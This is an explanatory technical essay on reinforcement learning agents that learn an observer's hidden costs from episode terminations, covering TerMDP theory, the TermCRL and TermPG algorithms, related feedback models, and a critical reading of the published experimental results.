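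Abel and colleagues drew random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, most with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting they tried, no reward could capture some of these sets. A suitable reward existed less often when the acceptable policies differed more from one another. Abel and colleagues also give an efficient algorithm that finds a suitable reward or proves that there is none, but it needs a full description of the environment and the task, which a passenger who can only stop the car doesn't provide.

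Some of these failures may come more from the task than from rewards. In another of their examples, two policies differ only in a state the agent never reaches, and the task requires one to be better. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) rules out this requirement because the two policies lead to identical experiences.

Bowling and colleagues also give exact conditions for when a reward based on the latest experience is enough, if the discount may vary from one experience to the next. The preferences must obey the four standard axioms of expected-utility theory and a new one. Under the new axiom, putting the same event before two possible futures may shrink the difference between them by a factor that depends only on the event, but it can't reverse which future is better.

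The irritated passenger breaks this axiom. The car should take the 5-point bonus if its record is clean, but refuse it after two offences. Because the right choice depends on what happened earlier, no reward and discount defined on the road state alone can represent it in both cases. Adding the total to the state solves the problem by making the two situations different states. Bowling and colleagues recommend the same solution for an agent that dislikes variable results, whose best action depends on how much it has already won.

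On the augmented state, the TerMDP is an ordinary decision process with an ordinary reward, so it doesn't go beyond what rewards can express. The augmentation lets the reward depend on a more informative state.

Miura's *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023) shows that several reward signals together can characterise any set of deterministic policies. But somebody then has to supply all of those signals, and Bowling and colleagues note that the extra expressive power comes from giving up at least one of the axioms.

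### Rewards with a memory

A designer could also let the reward depend on the past. For example, the car might lose no points for its first lane change, two for its second and eight for its third. The observer's wishes then directly affect the reward, even when the observer wouldn't stop the car.

Abel and colleagues doubt that rewards based on the full history are a reasonable target for learning, because the number of possible histories grows rapidly with their length. Reward machines avoid this problem by storing only the information needed to determine the reward. A reward machine has a few internal states that change as events happen, and the reward depends on the current state. *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* (2025) gives the example of a mining task in which the agent receives a reward of 1 for bringing gold to a market and 1.1 for platinum, but only if it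 completes the steps in the right order. The machine's internal state records what the agent has collected so far. Adding this state to the agent's own makes the reward Markov again, so standard algorithms apply.

An earlier paper, *Rewarding Behaviors*, presents an algorithm that automatically converts a decision process with history-dependent rewards, written in a suitable form, into an equivalent MDP. The accumulated cost in a TerMDP plays the same part as the internal states in that conversion, except that it is a running number instead of a short list.

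These methods require the designer to know which events the observer remembers and how much each one matters. A designer who doesn't know this could use a neural network that reads the whole history, which makes the best policy possible in principle, but the network would still have to learn to keep a running total.

### Comparing drives instead of stopping them

In preference-based reinforcement learning, people rank examples of behaviour. A passenger might watch two recorded drives and choose the better one, and a program would fit a reward function to many such choices. The passenger's preferences then become part of what the agent maximises. A jerky lane change lowers the car's reward even if the passenger would have tolerated it, and even if the car is about to be stopped anyway.

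Comparisons also provide information that a stop can't. The passenger can say which of two drives was better even if neither was bad enough to stop, or both were.

Fitting a reward to people's comparisons takes additional work, since somebody has to set up the comparisons and ask people to make them. The comparisons also have to cover the task itself if the fitted reward is to replace the original one. Otherwise people may prefer the calmer drive, and the agent could learn to stay behind a truck for the whole trip. The TerMDP keeps the task reward separate from the stops, and Tennenholtz and colleagues explicitly allow the two to conflict.

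A fitted reward can fail in a more basic way if it scores each step separately. Abel and colleagues proved that some rankings of whole runs cannot be expressed by any Markov reward. For example, a passenger who enjoys one overtaking manoeuvre but hates two could rank every pair of drives consistently. A program that adds up a fixed score for each step could not match that ranking without a record of how often the car had already overtaken.

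## Can the observer's hidden standards be learned from stops alone?

An agent that knew the hidden costs could plan around them, but in a TerMDP it only sees whether the observer stops it. Tennenholtz and colleagues prove that these observations are enough to learn the cost of every action the agent keeps trying, provided the observer adds up costs and stops the agent according to a logistic curve. They also give an algorithm, TermCRL, for problems small enough to write out as a table. The proof guarantees that the agent eventually learns the costs, but this can take a very long time.

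### Every quiet step is evidence

An episode contains at most one stop, but the observer could have stopped the agent at every step, so each step without a stop is also an observation.

Suppose the car has picked up three coins, and there are two theories about the passenger, both with a tolerance of 6. Either each coin counts 1 against that tolerance, or coins don't matter. The chance of a stop at the next step is 4.7% if coins matter and 0.25% if they don't, so a stop favours the theory that they matter by 19 to 1. The chance of driving 30 more steps without a stop is 23% if coins matter and 93% if they don't, so this outcome favours the theory that they don't matter by 4 to 1.

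The learner does the same for all possible costs at once. It looks for the costs that make the whole record of stops and quiet steps most probable, by maximising

Σ over quiet steps of log(1 − ρ(C − b)) + Σ over stops of log ρ(C − b) − λ × Σ c²

Here C is the accumulated cost under the candidate costs, including the cost of the latest action. The sums skip step H because the episode ends there regardless of the observer. The last term, called regularisation, penalises large costs, and λ sets its strength. Without it, an action that no stop has followed could get a cost of minus infinity, since a lower cost would always fit the record slightly better.

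Learning the hidden costs from stops is ordinary logistic regression, with the stops as the yes-or-no outcomes. There is one predictor for each combination of step number, state and action. It is 1 if the agent has already taken that action in that state at that step of the current episode, and 0 otherwise. The two-lane road with ten steps has 2 × 2 × 10 = 40 predictors. The hidden costs are the coefficients, so the accumulated cost is the sum of the coefficients whose predictors are 1. Tennenholtz and colleagues fold the tolerance into the costs of the first step, so the learner doesn't have to estimate it separately.

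Their Theorem 1 bounds the error of the resulting estimates. With probability at least 1 − δ, the following holds for every episode, every step before the last, every state and every action:

|estimated cost − true cost| ≤ constant × √(κ × S × A × H × L³ / n) × a logarithmic factor

The most important quantity is n, the number of times the agent has taken that action in that state at that step of an episode. The bound halves when n quadruples. S and A are the numbers of states and actions, and H is the horizon. L is an upper limit on the square root of the sum of the squared costs, and the agent has to know L in advance. The constant κ measures how flat the logistic curve can get.

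### From a total to its parts

The agent may not be able to learn each cost separately, because the observer reacts only to the total. Logistic regression often can't separate its coefficients. For example, if two actions always occur together in the data, the data determine only the sum of their costs.

The TerMDP avoids this problem because the total grows one action at a time. An agent that could see the exact chance of a stop at every step could invert the logistic curve to recover C − b. If the chance rose from 0.67% to 1.8%, C − b would have gone from −5 to −4, so the latest action must have added 1 to C. Real stops give only a noisy reading of each total, but the same subtraction works on average over many episodes.

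Learning the observer's standards from stops wouldn't work if the agent found out only at the end of an episode whether the observer had objected. Tennenholtz and colleagues give the example of an episode that passes through two states. Either state could have caused the objection, and the agent can't tell which until it has also seen an episode that skips one of them.

The proof makes this precise by counting how often two actions appear in the same total. In an episode with four observed steps, the counts are:

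| | Action 1 | Action 2 | Action 3 | Action 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action 1 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Action 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Action 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Action 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The first action is part of all four totals, but the last is part of only one. If every entry in the matrix were the same, the four costs would be impossible to separate. Tennenholtz and colleagues show that the matrix's smallest eigenvalue is at least 1/4, however long the episode is. Each episode therefore provides at least a fixed amount of information about every cost in it and every weighted combination of those costs.

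A known result on logistic regression bounds the error on all costs together. This global bound allows large errors on individual costs as long as they cancel out in the totals the agent has seen. The eigenvalue result then shows that the error on any one cost is at most the global bound times 2/√n.

That step makes the algorithm computable. With only the global bound, the uncertainty about an episode depends on the whole combination of actions in it, so a planner would have to compare entire histories. A separate bound for each cost lets the planner adjust the costs individually and then plan with the ordinary state and a running total, as it would if the costs were known.

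### Where the curve is flat

When the logistic curve is flat, a change in the total hardly changes the chance of a stop, so the agent needs many observations to detect it. The constant κ is the largest value of one divided by the slope of the curve, taken over every possible history. At C − b = x, the inverse slope is

1 / ρ′(x) = e^x + e^(−x) + 2

Its lowest value is 4, at the steepest point of the curve, where a stop has a chance of 50%. For the passenger who dislikes coins, with a tolerance of 6, it varies as follows:

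| Coins so far | Inverse slope | Average steps until a stop |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 405 | 404 |
| 3 | 22 | 21 |
| 6 | 4 | 2 |
| 9 | 22 | 1.05 |
| 12 | 405 | 1.002 |
| 30 | 26 billion | 1.00 |

The inverse slope is roughly the number of steps the agent must observe at a given total to estimate that total with a standard error of 1. The first coin raises the frequency of stops only from about once in 404 steps to about once in 149, so the agent needs about 2,200 steps with no coins and another 2,200 with one to be reasonably sure (two standard errors) that the coin made a difference. Detecting the sixth coin takes only about 36 steps at five coins and 36 at six, though the passenger will have stopped the car more than twenty times by then.

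An agent learns least about the observer when it behaves well. In the model, each coin counts against the agent by the same amount, whether it is the first or the sixth, so the agent can learn that amount from a few bad trips and apply it to good ones. But this relies on the logistic curve having the right shape at both ends. The people who supervised robots in the study by Teegavarapu and colleagues didn't follow such a curve closely, and an agent that learned their standards from its worst runs could misjudge how they would treat its best ones.

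The last row of the table shows a weakness of κ as a measure. If the car could collect a coin at each of 30 steps, κ would be about 26 billion, although the passenger would almost certainly stop the car long before it collected 30. The bound depends on the worst theoretically possible history, even if the agent never experiences it.

### TermCRL, line by line

Before each episode, TermCRL (Termination Confidence Reinforcement Learning) builds the most favourable model of the world that the data allow and acts as if it were true.

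1. For every step, state and action, it takes the average reward so far and adds two bonuses. One covers uncertainty about the reward and the other uncertainty about the next state. Both shrink in proportion to 1/√n.
2. It takes the estimated hidden cost of each action and subtracts that cost's uncertainty, which gives the most patient observer that the data don't rule out.
3. It computes the best policy for this model, using the ordinary state and the accumulated cost.
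4. It runs one episode with that policy.
5. It fits the costs again to the full record of stops and quiet steps.
6. It updates its visit counts, average rewards and estimated transition probabilities.

This strategy is known as optimism in the face of uncertainty. Since rewards are never negative, a more patient observer can only raise the value the agent expects. With high probability, the predicted reward under the favourable model is therefore at least as high as the best policy can achieve. If the agent collects less than predicted, some estimate along its route must have been too favourable, and each new visit there reduces the bonus.

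Optimism can be unpleasant for the passenger. When the program subtracts its uncertainty from the estimated cost of coins, the result may be negative, as if the passenger enjoyed them. The program then has an incentive to collect coins until the stops show otherwise. The theory measures only the reward lost this way and leaves out the passenger's discomfort.

The bonuses in the proof are also very large. On the ten-step road, with a tolerance of 6 and a cost of 1 per lane change, the formula subtracts more than 17 from the estimated cost of an action that the agent has tried a million times at the same step. With the bonuses as written, TermCRL would ignore the passenger for many millions of trips. Making it usable would mean shrinking the bonuses and giving up the guarantee.

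### How much reward the agent loses while learning

Regret is the total reward the agent loses during learning, compared with an agent that used the best policy from the start. Tennenholtz and colleagues prove that, with high probability, TermCRL's regret over K episodes is at most of the order of

√(κ × S² × A² × H^8.5 × L³ × K × log³(SAHK/δ))

Since the bound grows with the square root of K, the average loss per episode goes to zero as K increases. However, doubling the episode length multiplies the bound by about 19, not counting any change in κ or L.

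The exponent 8.5 is the sum of three parts. An error in a cost affects the total at up to H later steps, and each wrong stop can lose the agent up to H points. Together these contribute H⁴ under the square root. Adding up the uncertainty over all visits contributes H², and the error bound on each cost contributes the remaining H^2.5.

That last power doesn't match Theorem 1, which has only H under the root. The appendix has H^2.5 because a list of up to H visited pairs is a longer vector than the standard result allows. Only the appendix version leads to the stated regret, while the main text's version would give H^7. The appendix also seems to drop a factor when it simplifies the global bound. Keeping that factor gives H^9 and L^4 instead of H^8.5 and L^3.

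Tennenholtz and colleagues compare their bound with that of UCRL, an optimistic algorithm for ordinary decision processes. They say that having to learn the hidden costs adds a factor of √(κAH⁴L³). Dividing their bound by the part that comes from rewards and transitions gives H^4.5 instead of H⁴, but either way, learning the observer's standards contributes by far the most to the bound.

On the ten-step road, no policy can lose more than ten points per trip. Even ignoring L, the constants and the logarithms, the bound improves on that limit only after about 20 billion trips. Such bounds are usually very loose, and a real learner may do far better. The theorem is useful mainly because it shows that the task is possible without needing more data as the number of histories grows, and because it indicates what makes the task hard.

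### One verdict per episode

In *Reinforcement Learning with Trajectory Feedback*, Efroni, Merlis and Mannor (2020) study an agent that gets even less feedback. It sees its states and actions but receives only the sum of its rewards at the end of each episode. It can estimate the individual rewards by least squares, much as a shopper could work out the price of each item from enough receipts that show only the items and the total.

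Their optimistic algorithm has the lower regret bound, but it is impractical to compute because the bonus depends on the whole combination of visited pairs. They therefore also use Thompson sampling, which draws one random set of rewards from those that fit the data and plans as if it were correct. Each episode then requires solving only an ordinary planning problem, but the regret bound is somewhat higher.

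*On the Theory of Reinforcement Learning with Once-per-Episode Feedback* (Chatterji, Pacchiano and colleagues, 2021) studies an agent that receives a single yes or no per episode and tries to get as many yeses as possible. The chance of a yes is a logistic function of features of the whole episode. The main algorithm's regret bound grows with the square root of the number of episodes and with √κ. But the best policy may depend on the whole history, and the algorithm may be impractical to compute. A computable variant also assumes that the agent can explore every feature well enough, and its regret grows faster with the number of episodes.

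The TerMDP agent has two advantages over this one. It sees its task rewards directly, and it gets a yes or no at every step until the observer stops it. Its disadvantage is that a stop hides everything that would have come afterwards. A passenger who ends a bad thirty-step trip after ten steps gives no information about the other twenty, while a judge who watches the full episode gives a verdict on all thirty.

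For problems too large for a table, *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also finds a fundamental gap between learning from feedback at the end and learning from feedback at every step.

### Several verdicts per episode

Between these extremes, a person could judge a drive in sections. *Reinforcement Learning with Segment Feedback* (Du, Winnicki and colleagues, 2025) divides an episode into m equal segments. After each segment, the agent receives either the sum of its rewards or a thumbs up or down, where the probability of a thumbs up is a logistic function of that sum.

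With thumbs up or down, the regret bound of Du and colleagues contains the factor exp(H × r/(2m)), where H is the number of steps, m is the number of segments and r is the largest possible size of a reward. For 30 steps and r = 1, this factor is about 3.3 million with one segment, 148 with three and 4.5 with ten. The rewards in a long segment can add up to a very high or very low sum, where the curve is flat and the answer is nearly always the same. A short segment keeps the sum near the steep part of the curve. Du and colleagues also prove a lower bound with nearly the same exponential factor, so no algorithm can avoid it in the worst case.

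When the agent receives sums instead, the number of segments hardly matters, because the agent can tell a sum of 25 from a sum of 20 even when both would get the same thumbs up.

The trouble comes more from the logistic curve than from having only two possible answers. *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) includes a setting where each episode's label is either 0 or H and its average equals the total reward. The probability of the label H then rises linearly with the total reward, with no flat region where the labels stop being informative.

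Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Segment Reward Feedback under Linear Function Approximation*, extend these results to very large state spaces. They assume rewards and transitions are linear functions of a limited number of known features. The exponential factor is still unavoidable for yes-or-no answers, and the number of segments still matters little for sums. They also let the algorithm choose where to cut each episode, based on what happened in it. In their analysis this gained almost nothing, and equal segments gave the best bound.

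Liu and colleagues also describe a 2026 result by Zhuo and colleagues on an agent that sees its total reward but not which states and actions produced it. In the worst case, this agent's regret grows exponentially with episode length. The TerMDP agent depends just as heavily on an accurate record of what it did before each stop.

The agent in a TerMDP gets an answer at every step, but each answer depends on the sum since the start of the episode rather than on a one-step segment, so the total can still drift into a flat part of the curve. A passenger with a short memory would limit that drift, because the total would include only the last few actions. The proof for TermCRL doesn't cover such a passenger, but the results on segments suggest that an observer who forgets could be easier to learn from.

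### Can κ be avoided?

In 2022, Tennenholtz and colleagues didn't know whether another algorithm could depend much less on κ. They pointed out that the agent may not need to know the cost of every action to act well.

Most of the progress on κ has come from the logistic bandit, a simpler problem with no states and no later consequences. A learner repeatedly picks an option, gets a yes or a no with a logistic probability, and tries to collect as many yeses as possible. *Neural Logistic Bandits* (2025) summarises the history. A 2010 bound by Filippi and colleagues was proportional to κ. From 2020 onwards, researchers reduced this dependence by accounting for how much the answers vary at each point of the curve. In 2021, Abeille and colleagues proved a lower bound of the order of d√(T/κ*), where d is the number of unknown coefficients, T is the number of rounds, and κ* is the inverse slope at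 the best option.

In that bound, a flat curve makes the problem easier. The learner has trouble telling two options apart where the curve is flat, but choosing the wrong one does very little harm because both have nearly the same chance of a yes.

More recent algorithms achieve some of this benefit with little computation. *A Simple, Optimal and Efficient Algorithm for Online Exp-Concave Optimization* (2025) describes one whose regret is on the order of d√T log T + κ(d log T)². The κ term becomes negligible for large T. The algorithm needs only a fixed amount of memory and computing time per round.

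Other results still contain κ in the main term. *Logistic Bandits with Õ(√dT) Regret without Context Diversity Assumptions* (2026) covers learners with a limited number of options and drops an assumption about how varied their situations are, but the main term of its bound is κ√(dT). This can be a severe limitation because, as *Learning What to Recommend* (2026) notes, κ can grow exponentially with the size of the coefficients the learner has to allow for.

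The bandit results are compatible with the lower bound by Du and colleagues, though they seem to conflict at first, because the learners are trying to maximise different things. A bandit learner tries to get as many yeses as possible. In the segment problem, the thumbs up is only a clue to the underlying reward, and a mistake can lose the agent a lot of reward even where the chance of a thumbs up barely changes.

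The TerMDP is closer to the bandit in this respect, because hidden costs affect the agent only through the chance of a stop. The proof for TermCRL accounts for the difficulty of estimating costs where the curve is flat. But when it converts errors in the costs into lost reward, it uses the maximum slope everywhere, even where the curve is flat. A sharper proof could use the actual slope in both steps, so κ may matter less than it does in the published bound.

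But the benefit would probably be smaller than in a bandit, because the agent faces any added risk, even a small one, again at every step. This repeated risk is why a first coin is so damaging on a long trip.

### From stops to changing moods

An observer's mood can also affect an episode without ending it. For example, a bored user may ignore recommendations for a while and then come back. Tennenholtz and colleagues published a more general model in 2023, the dynamic contextual Markov decision process, that covers such cases.

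In this model, the ordinary state comes with a context that can change at every step. The context might be "interested", "bored" or "gone", and it affects both the reward and the next state. The agent sees each context as it occurs, but not how its actions affect future contexts.

The paper concentrates on a logistic version to keep the problem manageable. This version has M running totals for M + 1 contexts. Each action adds a hidden amount to every total, and old amounts are multiplied by α at each step. A softmax function, which extends the logistic function to more than two outcomes, turns the totals into the probabilities of the contexts. The TerMDP is the case with two contexts, "stopped" and "not stopped", and α = 1, so old amounts don't fade. With other contexts, the model can also represent a person who takes over for a few steps and then hands control back.

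Tennenholtz and colleagues motivate the running totals with the Rescorla-Wagner model, a psychological theory of how animals and people learn from repeated experience. They describe a recommender system that asks users to rate items. Each item slightly raises or lowers a user's engagement, these effects fade over time, and more engaged users are more likely to answer the next rating request.

The agent can again estimate the hidden effect of each action separately, with an error that shrinks with the square root of the number of visits. Planning optimistically is harder than in the TerMDP, where assuming a lower cost is always favourable. With many moods, raising the chance of one lowers the chance of the others, and each of the M totals could lie at the top or bottom of its plausible range, which gives 2^M combinations.

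The paper proves that checking M combinations is enough. The planner ranks the contexts by the reward it expects after each. It then assumes high totals for contexts above some cut-off and low totals for the rest, so it only has to find the best cut-off. With six totals, it checks six combinations instead of 64.

The regret bound for the resulting algorithm is on the order of √(H⁸ × M^6.5 × S² × A² × L⁴ × κ × K). Using the global bound directly would lower the regret bound by a factor of HML, but the algorithm would be impractical to compute. These powers of H aren't directly comparable with the 8.5 for TermCRL, because the 2023 paper scales the hidden effects differently.

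Tennenholtz and colleagues also built a neural-network version, DCZero, which extends MuZero, a program that plans with a model it has learned. They tested DCZero on simulated film recommendations. The simulated users' preferences came from a public database of film ratings, and their moods changed in response to what they were shown. In one version, users wanted more of what they had just enjoyed, and in the other they grew tired of it.

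DCZero earned more reward than plain MuZero in both versions. It also beat a variant of MuZero that received the last 30 observations, except when α was 0.1 and the users forgot almost everything within two steps. Its advantage grew as the users' memories became longer.

The comparison favours DCZero in two ways. The simulated users followed the logistic model exactly, so DCZero's main assumption was correct by design. And with an α of 0.99, an event still has 37% of its effect after 100 steps, when a 30-step record no longer includes it. The result shows that learning a running total can work much better than storing a short history if people keep such a total, but the experiment didn't test whether real people do.

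## How well does training with a learned model of the observer work?

TermCRL only works for problems small enough to write out as a table. For bigger problems, Tennenholtz and colleagues built TermPG (Termination Policy Gradient), which also learns the hidden costs from the stops but uses neural networks and has no guarantee. In their 2022 experiments, TermPG earned more reward on average than every baseline in all six tests. The lead was large in two tests and too small to distinguish from noise in two others, and it mostly disappears if TermPG uses an ordinary discount factor.

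### From runs to cost estimates

TermPG repeats five steps.

1. The agent runs a batch of episodes with its current policy.
2. The program cuts each episode into overlapping windows. There is one window for each step, reaching back at most w steps. The label is "stopped" if the observer ended the episode at the window's last step, and "not stopped" otherwise.
3. Three neural networks learn hidden costs from the labelled windows.
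4. For each recent step, the program takes the lowest of the three cost estimates. It adds these up and appends the total to the state.
5. A policy-gradient algorithm updates the policy, using a survival discount computed from the same total.

A drive that the passenger stops after 100 steps gives 99 windows labelled "not stopped" and one labelled "stopped". Each network takes one state and action at a time and outputs a cost. To predict a label, the program adds up a network's costs over the window, subtracts a learned tolerance, and applies the logistic function. It then adjusts the network to make the true labels more probable. Because no label refers to a single action, the costs are whatever numbers best predict the stops when added together.

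TermPG uses the same logistic regression as TermCRL, but its network can estimate the cost of a state the agent has never visited from similar states, which a table can't do. However, TermPG assumes that costs don't depend on the step number, so it can't represent a passenger who gets more sensitive towards the end of each trip.

The three networks have the same design but train on different random episodes, drawn from the latest 1,000. Their estimates tend to be similar for common situations and differ for rare ones. TermPG uses the lowest estimate, which makes it optimistic about unfamiliar actions, much as TermCRL is.

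Small disagreements between the estimates can add up, because the program picks the lowest one separately at each step. Suppose the three estimates vary independently around the true cost with a standard deviation of 0.1. The lowest is then about 0.085 too low on average, so a total over 30 steps is about 2.5 too low, or two and a half coins in the coin game.

### Scoring a run by its risk

Tennenholtz and colleagues point out that adding the total to the state is enough to make the best policy available. The survival discount is meant to help the agent find that policy.

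Two cars each drive another 30 steps without being stopped, earning a point per step. The first has collected no coins and the second has three. With a fixed discount factor of 0.99, both runs are worth 26.0 points, even though the second car was lucky not to be stopped. With the survival discount and a passenger who forgets nothing, the first run is worth 28.9 points and the second 16.2, so the agent learns something about coins from every run, even when the passenger never acts.

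However, TermPG probably counts the risk of a stop twice, because it applies the survival discount to real episodes, in which the agent already earns nothing after a stop. The published description doesn't correct for this. An agent trained exactly as described would behave roughly as if the passenger were twice as likely to stop it. The optimistic cost estimates have the opposite effect, so the two errors may partly cancel out.

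Random endings complicate policy-gradient methods more generally. *Reinforcement Learning with Random Time Horizons* (2025) notes that the usual theory assumes episodes of fixed or infinite length. It derives the correct formulas for episodes whose length depends on what the agent does, as in every TerMDP.

### A driving game and four small arcade games

In the driving game, Backseat Driver, the agent earns 0.1 points for each car that is on the screen and behind it. It sees the road from above, as simple maps of its own position, the other cars and the coins over the last four time steps. It can stay in its lane or move left or right.

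The other games come from *MinAtar* (Young and Tian, 2019), a set of five miniature Atari games on a 10 × 10 grid. Tennenholtz and colleagues used four of them and invented a hidden offence for each.

| Game | Main source of reward | Hidden offence |
|---|---|---|
| Space Invaders | Shooting aliens | An enemy bullet passes one cell away |
| Seaquest | Shooting enemy submarines and fish | The agent's submarine is at middle depth |
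| Breakout | Breaking bricks with a ball | The paddle is at the far left or right |
| Asterix | Picking up treasure | The agent is one cell away from an enemy |

Each offence counts as 1. The tolerance is 6 and the memory window is 30 steps, as in the coin game. An agent that stays where it shouldn't commits a new offence at every step, so if a paddle parks in a corner, the observer has a 92% chance of stopping the agent within about eight steps.

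All the methods used Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a policy-gradient algorithm, and each was trained five times on each task with different random seeds. The three baselines were a plain agent that made no special allowance for stops, a recurrent agent whose network carried a memory from one step to the next, and the plain agent with a fixed penalty whenever the observer stopped it.

Tennenholtz and colleagues also tried two variants of TermPG. One added the same kind of stop penalty, and the other subtracted a multiple of the estimated accumulated cost from the reward at every step. The table gives the average total reward, not counting penalties, and the standard deviation over the five seeds. In the "human model" test, the passenger is a program fitted to real people's stops.

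| Test | Plain | Recurrent | Stop penalty | TermPG | TermPG + stop penalty | TermPG + cost penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coins | 5.3 ± 0.8 | 3.4 ± 0.2 | 5.9 ± 1.4 | 8.7 ± 1.4 | 8.4 ± 1.3 | 6.0 ± 0.8 |
| Human model | 4.9 ± 1.5 | 5.0 ± 1.8 | 7.4 ± 1.7 | 8.3 ± 1.3 | 7.7 ± 0.3 | 11.8 ± 1.5 |
| Space Invaders | 5.2 ± 1.8 | 2.8 ± 0.05 | 7.6 ± 2.3 | 9.7 ± 1.1 | 11.8 ± 0.8 | 7.7 ± 1.4 |
| Seaquest | 0.6 ± 0.4 | 0.1 ± 0.3 | 0.4 ± 0.2 | 1.4 ± 0.8 | 0.3 ± 0.6 | 2.4 ± 1.0 |
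| Breakout | 1.4 ± 2.8 | 0.7 ± 0.6 | 0.5 ± 0.03 | 8.2 ± 0.3 | 5.1 ± 1.0 | 2.3 ± 2.3 |
| Asterix | 0.8 ± 0.3 | 0.7 ± 0.2 | 0.9 ± 0.2 | 1.0 ± 0.2 | 0.8 ± 0.1 | 1.7 ± 0.1 |

### How large is the gain?

TermPG without penalties scored 8.7 on coins, against 5.9 for the best baseline, and 8.2 in Breakout, against 1.4. Each method had only five seeds, so some of the gaps could be luck. The gap is about three times its standard error on coins and more than five times in Breakout. It is about twice the standard error in Space Invaders and Seaquest, which is suggestive, and less than one standard error with the human model and in Asterix, where it could easily be chance.

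The variants sometimes do much better. The cost penalty raises the score to 11.8 with the human model and to 1.7 in Asterix, both well above the baselines. But it cuts the Breakout score from 8.2 to 2.3. No version is best everywhere, and Tennenholtz and colleagues recommend tuning the penalties for each task. With real passengers, each round of tuning would require more unpleasant trips.

Some of the baselines are very weak. According to the *MinAtar* documentation, an agent that moves at random scores about 0.5 in Breakout without an outside observer. The stop-penalty baseline also scored 0.5, so it apparently learned almost nothing and is easy to beat.

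The arcade scores are low overall. *Emergence of Exploration in Policy Gradient Reinforcement Learning via Retrying* (2026) reports top scores of 251 in Breakout, 65 in Asterix and 881 in Space Invaders after 10 million steps of training on the ordinary games. TermPG couldn't be expected to match those scores, because its observer stops even a faultless player after about 400 steps on average. Still, an Asterix agent that picks up one treasure per episode has made little progress in the game, and a lead of 0.1 treasures means very little.

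The Seaquest scores are in further doubt because Tennenholtz and colleagues don't report which version of MinAtar they used. Versions up to 1.0.10 had a bug that made the oxygen bar flash to full just before the submarine ran out of oxygen, and according to the documentation, older results may not match newer ones.

Several claims in the text of Tennenholtz and colleagues don't match their own table:

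- The text describes TermPG as doubling the reward of the best baseline on coins. In the table, the gain is 47%.
- A figure caption gives the best TermPG variant's lead over the best baseline as 80% in Space Invaders, 150% in Seaquest, 410% in Breakout and 90% in Asterix. The table gives about 55%, 300%, 490% and 89%.
- The text plays down the effect of penalties on TermPG in the human-model test, but the cost penalty raised the score there by 42%.

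The table is more reliable than the caption, which gives too small a lead in two games and too large a lead in one. The caption's figures seem more likely to be left over from an earlier set of runs than to be exaggerated.

TermPG also took 67% longer to train than the plain agent on the same machine, because of its three extra networks. This hardly matters for a simulated game. With real observers, people's time and patience would be scarcer than computing time, but the experiments don't measure how many stops each method needed to reach a given score.

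### Which parts of TermPG matter

Tennenholtz and colleagues also trained TermPG with one part removed or changed at a time, a kind of test known as an ablation.

| Version | Coins | Human model | Space Invaders | Seaquest | Breakout | Asterix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full TermPG | 8.7 | 8.3 | 9.7 | 1.4 | 8.2 | 1.0 |
| Fixed discount of 0.99 | 6.9 | 5.9 | 4.4 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Average cost estimate, not the lowest | 7.8 | 8.8 | 5.2 | 0.7 | 1.3 | 1.0 |
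| Window half the true length | 7.2 | 7.2 | 9.7 | 2.4 | 7.9 | 0.8 |
| Window twice the true length | 8.3 | 8.4 | 11.1 | 2.2 | 10.3 | 1.0 |
| Best baseline, for comparison | 5.9 | 7.4 | 7.6 | 0.6 | 1.4 | 0.9 |

The agent in the fixed-discount row still learns the hidden costs and sees its estimate of their total, but it scores below the best baseline in every test except coins. Knowing how irritated the observer is apparently helps little unless the discount also depends on it.

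This result makes the main comparison harder to interpret, because the baselines also all used a fixed discount of 0.99. That discount reduces a reward 300 steps away to 5% of its value, whereas the survival discount would reduce it to 48% for a car that never touches a coin. The reported scores count every reward in full, so the baselines were trained to give later rewards less weight than the scores give them.

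No experiment tested a plain agent with no discount, or with a fixed one of about 0.9975, so it is unclear how much of TermPG's lead comes from modelling the observer and how much from looking further ahead. Looking further ahead probably doesn't explain the whole lead in Breakout, because an agent that breaks one or two bricks per episode doesn't survive long enough for distant rewards to matter much. On coins, the learned total seems to help by itself, since TermPG with the fixed discount scored 6.9 and the plain agent scored 5.3.

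The evidence is mixed on whether optimism is also essential, as Tennenholtz and colleagues claim. Using the average cost estimate instead of the lowest made no difference in Asterix and slightly raised the score with the human model. On coins, the score fell by an amount that could be noise. But in Breakout it fell from 8.2 to 1.3, and in Space Invaders it nearly halved. One plausible reason is that early estimates often attribute costs to the wrong thing. An agent that relies on them may avoid a harmless action and never learn that it is harmless.

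The form of the optimism also matters a lot. Another version subtracted a multiple of the spread between the networks' estimates from their average. This raised the Breakout score to 10.9 but cut the Space Invaders score to 2.8. Giving the agent a direct bonus for trying actions with uncertain costs mostly hurt performance, and with the larger of two bonuses it scored only 0.2 in Breakout.

In Space Invaders, the recurrent baseline, the spread-based optimism and the larger bonus all scored 2.8, with almost no variation between seeds. Such different methods are unlikely to agree so closely unless they all learned the same simple strategy, such as firing from one spot until the agent is hit. The settings may have encouraged this, because PPO's optional reward for varied behaviour, which helps keep a policy from settling too early, was set to zero.

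Assuming the wrong length for the observer's memory did little harm. With a window twice the true length, TermPG did about as well as with the correct one, and better in three games. This may be because the two windows hold the same steps for the first 30 steps of an episode, and few agents in these games seem to have lasted much longer. Halving the window lowered the score by 17% on coins, 13% with the human model and 20% in Asterix, so the claim that performance was almost unaffected is slightly overstated.

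These tests varied only the length of the observer's memory. The observer still added up a cost for each step, and the probability of stopping the agent was a logistic function of the total. Tennenholtz and colleagues didn't test, for example, an observer who objects to combinations of actions or one whose standards change from week to week.

### Why agents with a memory did worse

The recurrent agent's network can keep a record of the past, so in principle it could learn to count coins and find the best policy without a learned model of the observer. But it scored lower than the plain agent in five of the six tests and about the same in the other.

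A recurrent agent can always ignore its memory and act like a memoryless one. If it does worse than a memoryless agent, training must have failed to find a better policy that the recurrent agent could represent.

Part of the difficulty is that the recurrent agent has little to learn from. A thousand steps of driving give TermPG's cost networks about a thousand yes-or-no labels. The recurrent agent receives only rewards, which also depend on the traffic, its later actions and luck. It has to discover from these rewards that coins matter, add up and expire after 30 steps. The slight extra risk from a first coin is very hard to detect in the total reward of a few dozen drives.

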